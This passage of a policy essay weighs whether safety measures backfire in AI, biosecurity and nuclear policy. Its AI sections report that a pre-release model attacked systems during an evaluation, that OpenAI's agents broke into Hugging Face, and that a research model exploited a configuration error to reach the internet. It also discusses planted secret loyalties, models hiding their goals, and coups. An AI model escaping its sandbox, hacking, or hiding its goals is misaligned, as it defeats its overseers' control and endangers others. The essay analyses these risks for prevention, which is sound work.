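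The evaluation can be only partly defended on the grounds that it is better to discover such behaviour during testing than after release. OpenAI (2026) said that the pre-release model involved was an internal prototype it had never intended to release, so without the evaluation that model might never have attacked anyone. But other developers can learn from the incident. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate what motivated the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. The break-in was clearly harmful, and whether the evaluation did more good than harm depends on whether its lessons prevent something worse.

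Even successful tests can lead to damage. AI tools now find many software security flaws, and organisations rush to repair them before hackers can exploit them. This rush can cause faults, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Within about a week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose network failure grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to repairing flaws that AI had found.

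The link to AI is weaker for the other outages. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer, and the Trump administration saw no sign that the outages were connected or malicious. The evidence shows that rushed repairs can do harm, but leaving known flaws unrepaired exposes them to attackers, who can also use AI to find them. This is probably the easiest of these disputes to settle, because outages and break-ins happen soon enough for people to count.

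### Reliable AI in the wrong hands

Successful alignment research could also help the kind of authoritarian leader Greaves and MacAskill describe. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why advanced AI would make it easier to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that obey a single person could replace them.

That loyalty might be open, for instance if a head of state insisted that military robots follow the commander-in-chief's orders and nobody specified what they should do when an order was illegal. The head of an AI company could also create a secret loyalty by telling its AI workforce to build one into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later ones, including those the army buys. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to design weapons or hack into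 military equipment. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough for a coup, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Training with human feedback makes a model more helpful, including to people with harmful aims. It also teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training can remove these refusals. The developers of constitutional AI, a variant in which an AI model supplies the feedback, acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

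Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think alignment has to increase this risk. An AI that served everyone's interests would not help some people subjugate the rest. An AI that kept its original goals would also be less useful to an aspiring dictator than one that adapted to its owner's changing wishes, but those original goals might later conflict with the goals of the people it was built to serve.

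Coups are also possible if alignment fails. Forethought points out that someone might seize power with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, and later lose it to them. People would be less likely to attempt a coup with AI systems that were obviously misaligned. Alignment research therefore seems to increase the risk of a coup most if AI systems would otherwise be obviously misaligned. If they would otherwise hide their misalignment, the research may have more effect on who ends up in power than on whether anyone attempts a coup.

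So far, the evidence is these arguments, plus demonstrations that a model can hide its goals until it can act on them. This makes the harm plausible but doesn't show how large it is, so it isn't enough to determine whether alignment research does more to prevent AI takeover than to help human tyrants.

Forethought believes safeguards could reduce the risk of a coup to very low levels if work on them starts now. It recommends rules against helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers. Some of these safeguards depend on alignment research, because developers must know how to train a model to refuse illegal orders reliably. But such training gives little protection against the people who control the training. If the result from Baines and colleagues carries over to real systems, an insider might need only a few hundred examples to change how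 a model behaves, and the model could still endorse its old rules in conversation.

Safeguards against coups can also conflict with safeguards against other kinds of misuse. Forethought wants developers to share their most capable systems with several independent groups, so that nobody has a monopoly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, leaves it more open to catastrophic misuse than any other form of release. Sharing a system with a few carefully chosen groups would avoid the worst of that danger, but each additional group could also misuse it.

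## Attempts to slow AI development

Slowing AI down may seem a safer way to help than safety research, which critics of human feedback fear can speed AI up. Slowing down would give researchers more time to learn how to control each generation of models before the next one arrives. The need for that time has become more urgent because AI now helps to build its own successors. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes the fear that this loop could accelerate progress until people lose control of it. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing the frontier" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

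Pacing means choosing how fast AI research proceeds, while a pause stops it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks stopping and later resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, but expects governments to try some form of pacing before long.

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the slowing itself. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes people to the danger at each level for longer. In one version of the model, moving computing power from customers to safety work early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying AI. The best rule Gan tested that also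 slowed capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they illustrate how slowing AI could be better than doing nothing and yet hardly better than funding more safety work.

### Progress that builds up during a slowdown

If governments stopped companies from training larger models, factories would still make chips and researchers would still find better algorithms. When the pause ended, a company could use this stock of unused progress, called an overhang, all at once. The resulting jump might be more dangerous than steady progress, because nobody would have learned what goes wrong with the models in between.

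Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. If a rule limits how capable models may be but not the research behind them, companies will accumulate algorithms that they can't yet use and that a rival could steal. Limits on computing power have a similar problem. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish audited figures on their use of computing power and to cap the share that goes to capability research. In their example, a company devotes 64% to this research. If it obeyed a 15% cap and then returned to 64%, its computing power for capability research would more than quadruple.

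Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Governments could also lift the limits gradually, or never. They are right, but their argument makes the value of a slowdown depend on how people use the time. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to adopt more durable rules. If governments didn't, the world would face the overhang with only a year's extra safety research.

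### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused frontier training twice in 2026. In August, it shifted resources from training to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and that early evidence suggested a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. About a month later, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused again for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

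The pauses were too short to test the overhang argument, since few chips or algorithmic advances can accumulate in a few weeks. They also did little to slow the general trend. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 in figures that OpenAI published in November, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model.

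The better argument for the pauses is that OpenAI used them to fix problems. The August pause did not prevent the second escape, but after the September pause OpenAI tightened its security and trained its most advanced models without internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, also argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

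OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as critics of unilateral pauses would predict. But OpenAI's loss makes the world more dangerous only if the companies that gained are less careful than OpenAI.

### A limit on how well models predict text

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a way to share this burden. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before exceeding each limit. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance,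 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based on it the week before. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the rule would forbid companies from going below a certain value.

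Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared limits and published Anthropic's loss figures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as the measure. One is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, compared with o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

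OpenAI's figures support Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Pretraining has since begun to improve again, so such a limit would restrict progress more now.

Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game, because a company could change its training in ways that worsen the number without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives that letter a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

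These two drawbacks could make the limit useless, but the third could make it harmful. If companies can't improve pretraining, they have more reason to gain capability through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from their makers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks with rewards) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Citing Kaplan's reply, Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the time to find better training methods, which would add to the overhang.

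Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit. They say it is incomplete because it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but not harmful unless it takes the place of better rules, and they expect it to make further rules easier to add. This doesn't fully answer Kaplan, because a limit can push companies towards riskier training even if no better rule was available. Kaplan proposes tracking other measures besides loss, including a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

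### Losing the lead to someone less careful

A shared limit on AI development restrains only the companies that accept it. If careful developers slow down and others don't, a less careful one may be the first to build dangerous AI. In American debates, this worry is usually about China.

Parrack answers that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that this matters more than its lead of a few months in research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The American company could therefore slow down somewhat without falling behind. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

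There is less room to slow down than the nine-to-one ratio suggests. Suppose the Chinese company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, and the American one obeys a 15% cap. With 3.5 times as much computing power in total, the American company then has about 0.8 times as much for this research as its rival (3.5 × 0.15 ÷ 0.64). It would keep its head start for a while but eventually lose it, unless its better AI systems helped enough with the research.

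Parrack also argues that pacing may slow the United States little or not at all, because accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. This argument eases the concern about China but weakens the original case for pacing. If careful work is just as fast, pacing gives nobody extra time to prepare, so its benefit has to come from fewer accidents and better security.

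### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how delay and displacement trade off. Suppose that without a pause there is an 80% chance that a careful developer leads when AI becomes dangerous and a 20% chance that a careless one does. The risk of catastrophe is 10% under the careful developer and 40% under the careless one, so the total risk is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%.

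A pause delays the danger by two years. The careful developer uses the time for safety research, which cuts its risk to 6%, while the careless developer learns nothing and stays at 40%. If the pause doesn't affect who leads, the total risk falls to 12.8%. But the pause may also raise the chance that the careless developer leads, which we can call q. The pause breaks even when

(1 − q) × 6% + q × 40% = 16%,

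which gives q ≈ 29%. So the pause does good if it raises the careless developer's chance of leading by less than nine percentage points, and harm if it raises it by more.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much the two years achieve:

| Careful developer's risk after the pause | Break-even chance that the careless developer leads | Rise the pause can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35% | 15 points |
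| 6% | 29% | 9 points |
| 8% | 25% | 5 points |
| 9% | 23% | 3 points |

An overhang would move the result to a lower row of the table. If a sudden jump after the pause erased half of the safety gain, the careful developer's risk would be 8% instead of 6%, and a rise of only five points would cancel the pause's benefit.

Nobody knows any of these numbers. Someone who thinks q could reasonably be anywhere from 22% to 40% will find that the pause does good on some estimates and harm on others, even if they are sure about the 6%. Under the maximality rule, the pause is then neither better nor worse than carrying on. Advocates can reply that this assumes the careless developer ignores the pause. An enforced international agreement might keep q at 20% or lower, in which case the pause would reduce the risk in every row of the table.

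### Export controls

The American lead in computing power depends partly on export controls, and Parrack lists the failure of those controls among the possible objections to pacing. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions are meant to slow China directly, but they also give it a reason to build its own chips, which the United States would not control.

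There is some evidence that this is happening. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 Nvidia chips designed to comply with the original controls. In September 2025, Huawei announced new generations of AI chips for 2026, 2027 and 2028.

Supporters of the controls can point out that China still lacks computing power. DeepSeek acknowledged in December 2025 that its V3.2 model had less knowledge of the world than the leading proprietary models because it was trained with less computing power. Parrack's nine-to-one estimate dates from October 2026, four years after the controls began. China had also made chip self-sufficiency a national goal by 2015, so it would probably have built its own industry anyway, though perhaps more slowly. The controls seem to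 have preserved a large gap in computing power but a much smaller one in what the models can do. Whether they reduce risk in the long run depends on how long the gap in computing power lasts, and on whether China would have joined an agreement to slow down if the United States had kept selling it chips.

### Political opposition

Campaigns for AI regulation may also provoke opponents who are richer and better organised than the campaigners. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (groups that raise and spend money to influence elections). Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state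 AI laws in court.

It is hard to tell how much of this opposition the campaigners caused. Companies often lobby against rules that would cost them money, so the industry would probably have organised against state laws even if nobody had called for a slowdown. The opposition has also had defeats. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. California and New York both enacted AI safety laws later that year, though New York's governor insisted on weakening her state's law.

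The companies' position changed in 2026. Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing after the summer's incidents, and Brockman went from funding opponents of regulation to proposing limits on superintelligence. This suggests that the backlash was not permanent, although a company that supports limits it helped write can still oppose other laws. Leicht warns that until pacing is clearly defined, opponents will misrepresent what its supporters want. He urges advocates to work out the details now, because policymakers may otherwise adopt a flawed version later.

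## Biosecurity: warnings, pathogen research and biodefence

Biosecurity, the effort to prevent accidental and deliberate releases of dangerous germs, has a longer history than AI safety, so some of its backfire pathways can be checked against real events. Longtermists support it mainly because an engineered pandemic might be able to end humanity. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Millett and Snyder-Beattie supposed that spending $250 billion would cut the risk of extinction from this source by at least 1%. Like Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI work, this estimate does not account for the possibility that the spending makes things worse.

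### Warnings that reach an attacker

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, distinguished several kinds in *Information Hazards* (2011). A pathogen's genetic sequence could help someone who already wants to make that pathogen. A general idea can be dangerous even without details, because people then know what to look for. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to facts that are already public. An attacker has many possible weapons to consider and limited time, so it helps to know which ones defenders fear most. Some people have the same worry about warnings of powerful AI.

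The best-known example is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to al-Qaeda's military chief in April 1999, which a journalist later found on a computer he had bought in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by often worrying in public about how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda began a small anthrax programme the next month. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that the warning may have come from William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In 1997, Cohen had held up a bag of sugar on television and said how many people in Washington the same amount of anthrax could kill.

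The warnings may not have created al-Qaeda's interest. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced it to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda's formal structure included a committee on weapons of mass destruction from the early 1990s, and bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. The memo is good evidence that public warnings influenced what one leader paid attention to, but weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would not otherwise have pursued biological weapons.

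The programme also failed. It started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the first scientist al-Qaeda recruited never obtained a dangerous strain. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and the American-led invasion of Afghanistan forced his successor to abandon the laboratory in 2001. As the Combating Terrorism Center points out, even the American and Soviet weapons programmes ran into serious difficulties, and Aum Shinrikyo had failed with far more money. Zawahiri seems to have got the mistaken idea from his enemies that such weapons were simple to make. Al-Qaeda might have killed more people if he had tried something easier.

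So the warnings probably did little harm in this case, though a more capable group could have made better use of them. The warnings also encouraged governments to prepare for biological attacks, and some of those preparations created new dangers.

### Defensive programmes and the people inside them

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had spent years working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Investigators believed that his vaccine programme was in trouble and that he expected an attack to revive interest in it. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

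A panel of scientists later reviewed the laboratory evidence. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the FBI had correctly identified the strain but could not prove from the science alone where the spores came from. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the panel thought investigators had overstated this evidence but did not contradict their conclusion. The FBI and the Justice Department replied that they had relied on the whole investigation, including conventional police work that the panel had not reviewed.

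Doubts about Ivins's guilt do little to weaken the case that biodefence can arm an attacker. If he was guilty, a defensive programme gave him his skills, his material and perhaps his motive. If he was innocent, the culprit still used a strain that laboratories kept largely for testing vaccines, and so probably got it, directly or indirectly, from defensive research. The attacks killed five people, but that doesn't show that American biodefence did more harm than good, since the same research also produced vaccines and treatments.

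The US government responded to the letters by expanding this kind of research. In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the number of high-containment laboratories registered to work with the most dangerous agents had grown from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. No agency was responsible for deciding how many the country needed. If the risk from each laboratory had stayed the same, the total risk would have more than tripled in four years. Stricter security checks on staff after 2001 should have lowered the risk per laboratory, but it is unclear by how much.

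The government still pays for such work. In November 2026, Boston University (2026) announced a federal grant of $57.5 million over five years for its infectious disease laboratories, which make up one of the country's two national biocontainment laboratories. Defenders of the laboratories can argue that researchers will study dangerous germs somewhere, and that a well-funded laboratory is the safest place to do it.

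### Making viruses more dangerous in order to study them

An accident could do far more damage with a germ that, unlike anthrax, spreads easily between people. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States announced that they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn whether the virus could start a human pandemic and which changes in wild strains to watch for. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape or that somebody would copy the work.

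In the most disputed kind of gain-of-function research, scientists change a germ in ways that may make it more harmful or more contagious. The US government stopped funding the riskiest experiments in 2014 and lifted the ban three years later (Smithsonian Magazine, *NIH Lifts Ban on Funding High-Risk Virus Research*).

During the pause, the two sides published estimates of the risk. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby used past rates of laboratory infection to estimate that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. This implied between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that these rates did not reflect the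 special precautions in his own laboratory. He calculated that an accident there would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Fouchier calculated his by multiplying several small probabilities, which is only correct if the safeguards fail independently. A careless or malicious worker could defeat several of them at once, so his estimate is very hard to believe. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more plausible, but it relies on accident records from laboratories that mostly did other work.

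The benefits are even harder to estimate. *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016), produced by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for the US government, mostly compared the risk from altered viruses with the risk from natural ones, because the data on laboratory accidents were too poor to estimate absolute risk reliably. It described the benefits but didn't convert them into lives saved. At the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, a laboratory would have to save 2,000 lives a year to offset its risk. Better flu surveillance or a better vaccine could conceivably save that many, but nobody has shown that these experiments did.

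Research may already have caused a pandemic. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, although flu viruses normally change a lot in twenty years. Many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they are right, research can cause pandemics, but the 1977 strain was an old virus rather than an enhanced one.

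### Looking for the next pandemic in animals

Virus hunters collect samples from wild animals, hoping to find dangerous viruses before they reach people. The United States spent about $200 million on a ten-year programme of this kind called PREDICT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration restarts disease research after backlash* (2020). The Trump administration ended it in October 2019, shortly before the first known cases of COVID-19.

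PREDICT detected about a thousand viruses and trained local scientists in dozens of countries, but it didn't predict COVID-19. Its critics consider predicting pandemics hopeless. Carroll and colleagues, who favoured a much larger search, estimated in *The Global Virome Project* (2018) that mammals and birds carry about 1.67 million unknown viruses; a thousand is 0.06% of that. They thought a $1.2 billion search could find about 70% of them. However, a catalogue of viruses would not show which ones would infect people, or when.

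Searching for viruses in wild animals might be more dangerous if it succeeds than if it fails. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, has argued that if scientists identified the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic and published their genomes, thousands of people with laboratory training could make them. People who collect or study the viruses could also accidentally infect themselves. Defenders of this research reply that people who live near wild animals are already exposed to these viruses, and that trained local teams can detect outbreaks early.

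The US Agency for International Development (USAID) nevertheless launched a $125 million successor, DEEP VZN, in October 2021. Two months later, two White House biosecurity officials privately advised the agency's head to shut it down. USAID did so in July 2023, citing "the relative risks and impact of our programming", as the BMJ Group reported. Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* adds that DEEP VZN had received about a tenth of its money and had not been allowed to begin fieldwork. The shutdown is evidence that well-informed officials thought the project might backfire, but there are no results to show whether they were right.

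The origin of COVID-19 would be important evidence in this dispute, but it remains unknown. The virus may have escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, perhaps after scientists had altered it, or it may have spread to people from wild or farmed animals. In January 2025, the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence. In June 2025, a World Health Organization scientific advisory group found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but would not rule out a laboratory accident because China had withheld important data.

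If SARS-CoV-2 came from a laboratory, one accident did more harm than the research that led to it could plausibly have done good. If it came from animals, the pandemic shows why people want to monitor such viruses, but also that a decade of monitoring did not stop this one. Neither origin would settle whether a different project, with different viruses and better precautions, was worth the risk.

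### Bans on risky research

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to write a new policy within 120 days (White House, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025). A stricter oversight policy from 2024 had been due to take effect the next day (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*), and its replacement took more than 14 months.

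*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans funding for experiments that could do serious harm to society, for example by making a germ spread more easily. An independent body must review borderline projects, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. Officials must consider information hazards when they judge a project's potential harm. The policy covers every biological agent, whereas earlier rules applied to listed agents or those that might cause a pandemic.

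The ban could also backfire. The American Society for Microbiology objected that it would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch has wanted tighter controls for years, but in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* he warns that officials could apply this policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive".

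Some of the early effects support the critics. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so these projects were unlikely to start a pandemic. The policy also doesn't yet restrict privately funded work at institutions that take no federal money. If the ban pushed risky research to those institutions, or to countries with weaker rules, the research could end up less well supervised, much as a pause by careful AI companies could put careless ones in the lead.

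Virus hunting has had a similar history. In 2020, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) started its own network to study emerging diseases, then ended it as "unsafe" in June 2025. GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for global health research, reported that this halted surveillance of people, animals and insects near the forests of the Congo and the Amazon. Congress then forced the NIH to restore the network for at least a year. The revived network is not allowed to look for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers in SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) think conflicts with its purpose. It continues some of the less dangerous work, such as research on how people in Peru catch dengue from insects.

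### When one optimist can decide for everyone

Suppose ten laboratories independently make the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 90% chance of realising this and staying silent. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

With five laboratories it would be 41%, and with twenty, 88%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, the member most optimistic about the action decides for everyone. One member's honest mistake is enough, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning.

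Something like this can happen with scientific journals. After Canadian scientists re-created horsepox, a probably extinct relative of smallpox, two journals rejected their paper and a third published it in 2018. The two journals may have had reasons besides safety for rejecting it, but one acceptance was enough to make the work public.

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for instance by following a majority vote. If at least six of the ten laboratories had to agree before anyone published, the chance of a mistake would fall from 65% to about one in 6,800.

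That figure is too optimistic in practice, because experts read the same papers and often make the same mistakes. If the ten laboratories always erred together, the chance of a harmful publication would be 10% with or without a vote. A rule that lets any single member block publication also has a drawback, because the most pessimistic member then decides for everyone. If publishing would do good, and each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it.

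### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists publicised a danger that few people had heard of. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might spread through much of the living world. They called on scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and on funders not to pay for such work, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe.

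The usual reason for keeping quiet was weaker here because the group thought that making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would be very expensive, so an attacker could do little with the warning for now. Some scientists, including members of the group, had already been working openly towards mirror cells. If the group had stayed silent, that work could have continued, and a private promise among 38 people would not have bound anyone else. The group also published a technical report of about 300 pages, which let other scientists check its reasoning. The unilateralist's curse was less of a concern than it would be for one alarmed scientist, because many specialists from different fields had to agree before publication.

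Openness seems to have worked so far. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research should stop, and advisers to UNESCO recommended a precautionary moratorium. The U.S. Government included the creation of mirror organisms in its funding ban of July 2026, less than two years after the warning. Huxiu notes that no government has yet outlawed the research and that scientists disagree about whether to ban it. Mirror-image molecules could make useful medicines, and the scientists who issued the warning want research on them to continue.

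It is too early to be sure that the warning did more good than harm, because its benefits are likely to appear before any harms. Researchers can drop a project within months, but someone who noticed mirror life because of the warning might need decades to act on it and would have good reason to hide the attempt. Even so, this is probably the best case for a public warning in biosecurity, because the danger was distant and the people who could create it soonest were willing to listen.

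### What secrecy costs

Secrecy about biological risks can cause harm, even if it avoids helping an attacker. After anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The government did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992. Until then, foreign scientists argued about the cause, and people who ran similar laboratories could not learn from the accident. Secrecy can also make a defensive programme look like preparation for an attack.

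China's refusal to share data on the origin of COVID-19 has had a similar effect. If the cause was a laboratory accident, other laboratories may be repeating the same mistake. If it was the animal trade, governments may be restricting useful research while they neglect the markets and farms where the next pandemic could begin.

Secrecy also protects bad arguments for caution from criticism. The White House officials who opposed DEEP VZN raised their concerns in private, and USAID told Senate staff about its decision without announcing it. The public learned of it from a journalist two months later. Supporters of virus hunting had no chance to answer the officials' case, and anyone who found that case convincing could not use it to question the NIH's network, which continued for almost two more years.

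## Nuclear risk: arms control, defences and non-proliferation

Precautions in biosecurity mostly backfire through accidents, leaks and lone attackers, whereas in nuclear policy the main danger is that rival governments watch each other's precautions and respond. A measure that would make war less likely if the other side did nothing can make war more likely, or more deadly, once the other side reacts.

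### Reactors in exchange for promises

President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States would help other countries with reactors, fuel and training if they promised to use this help only for peaceful purposes. The programme led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 contains a similar bargain.

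The skills and materials used in peaceful nuclear programmes are also useful for making bombs. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, both on condition that India use them peacefully. India used the reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, which it carried out in 1974 and described as peaceful.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether India was typical. He used statistical models and data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 to compare countries that received such help with countries that didn't. Recipients were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when the help looked innocuous, such as training scientists or providing a power reactor. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help makes a bomb cheaper and quicker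 to build, which tempts leaders who later face a military threat.

A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, so some of the agreements may result from that wish. Suppliers seem to have done little to screen out such governments. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann found very little sign that concern about proliferation determined who received help. Matthew Kroenig was among the critics who replied to him in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2010). In his own research, Kroenig blames a narrower kind of help, such as plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium.

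*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. More than 15 countries have pursued weapons since the first power reactor opened in 1954. *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), a summary of Miller's work, names only five that began pursuing them after starting an energy programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan.

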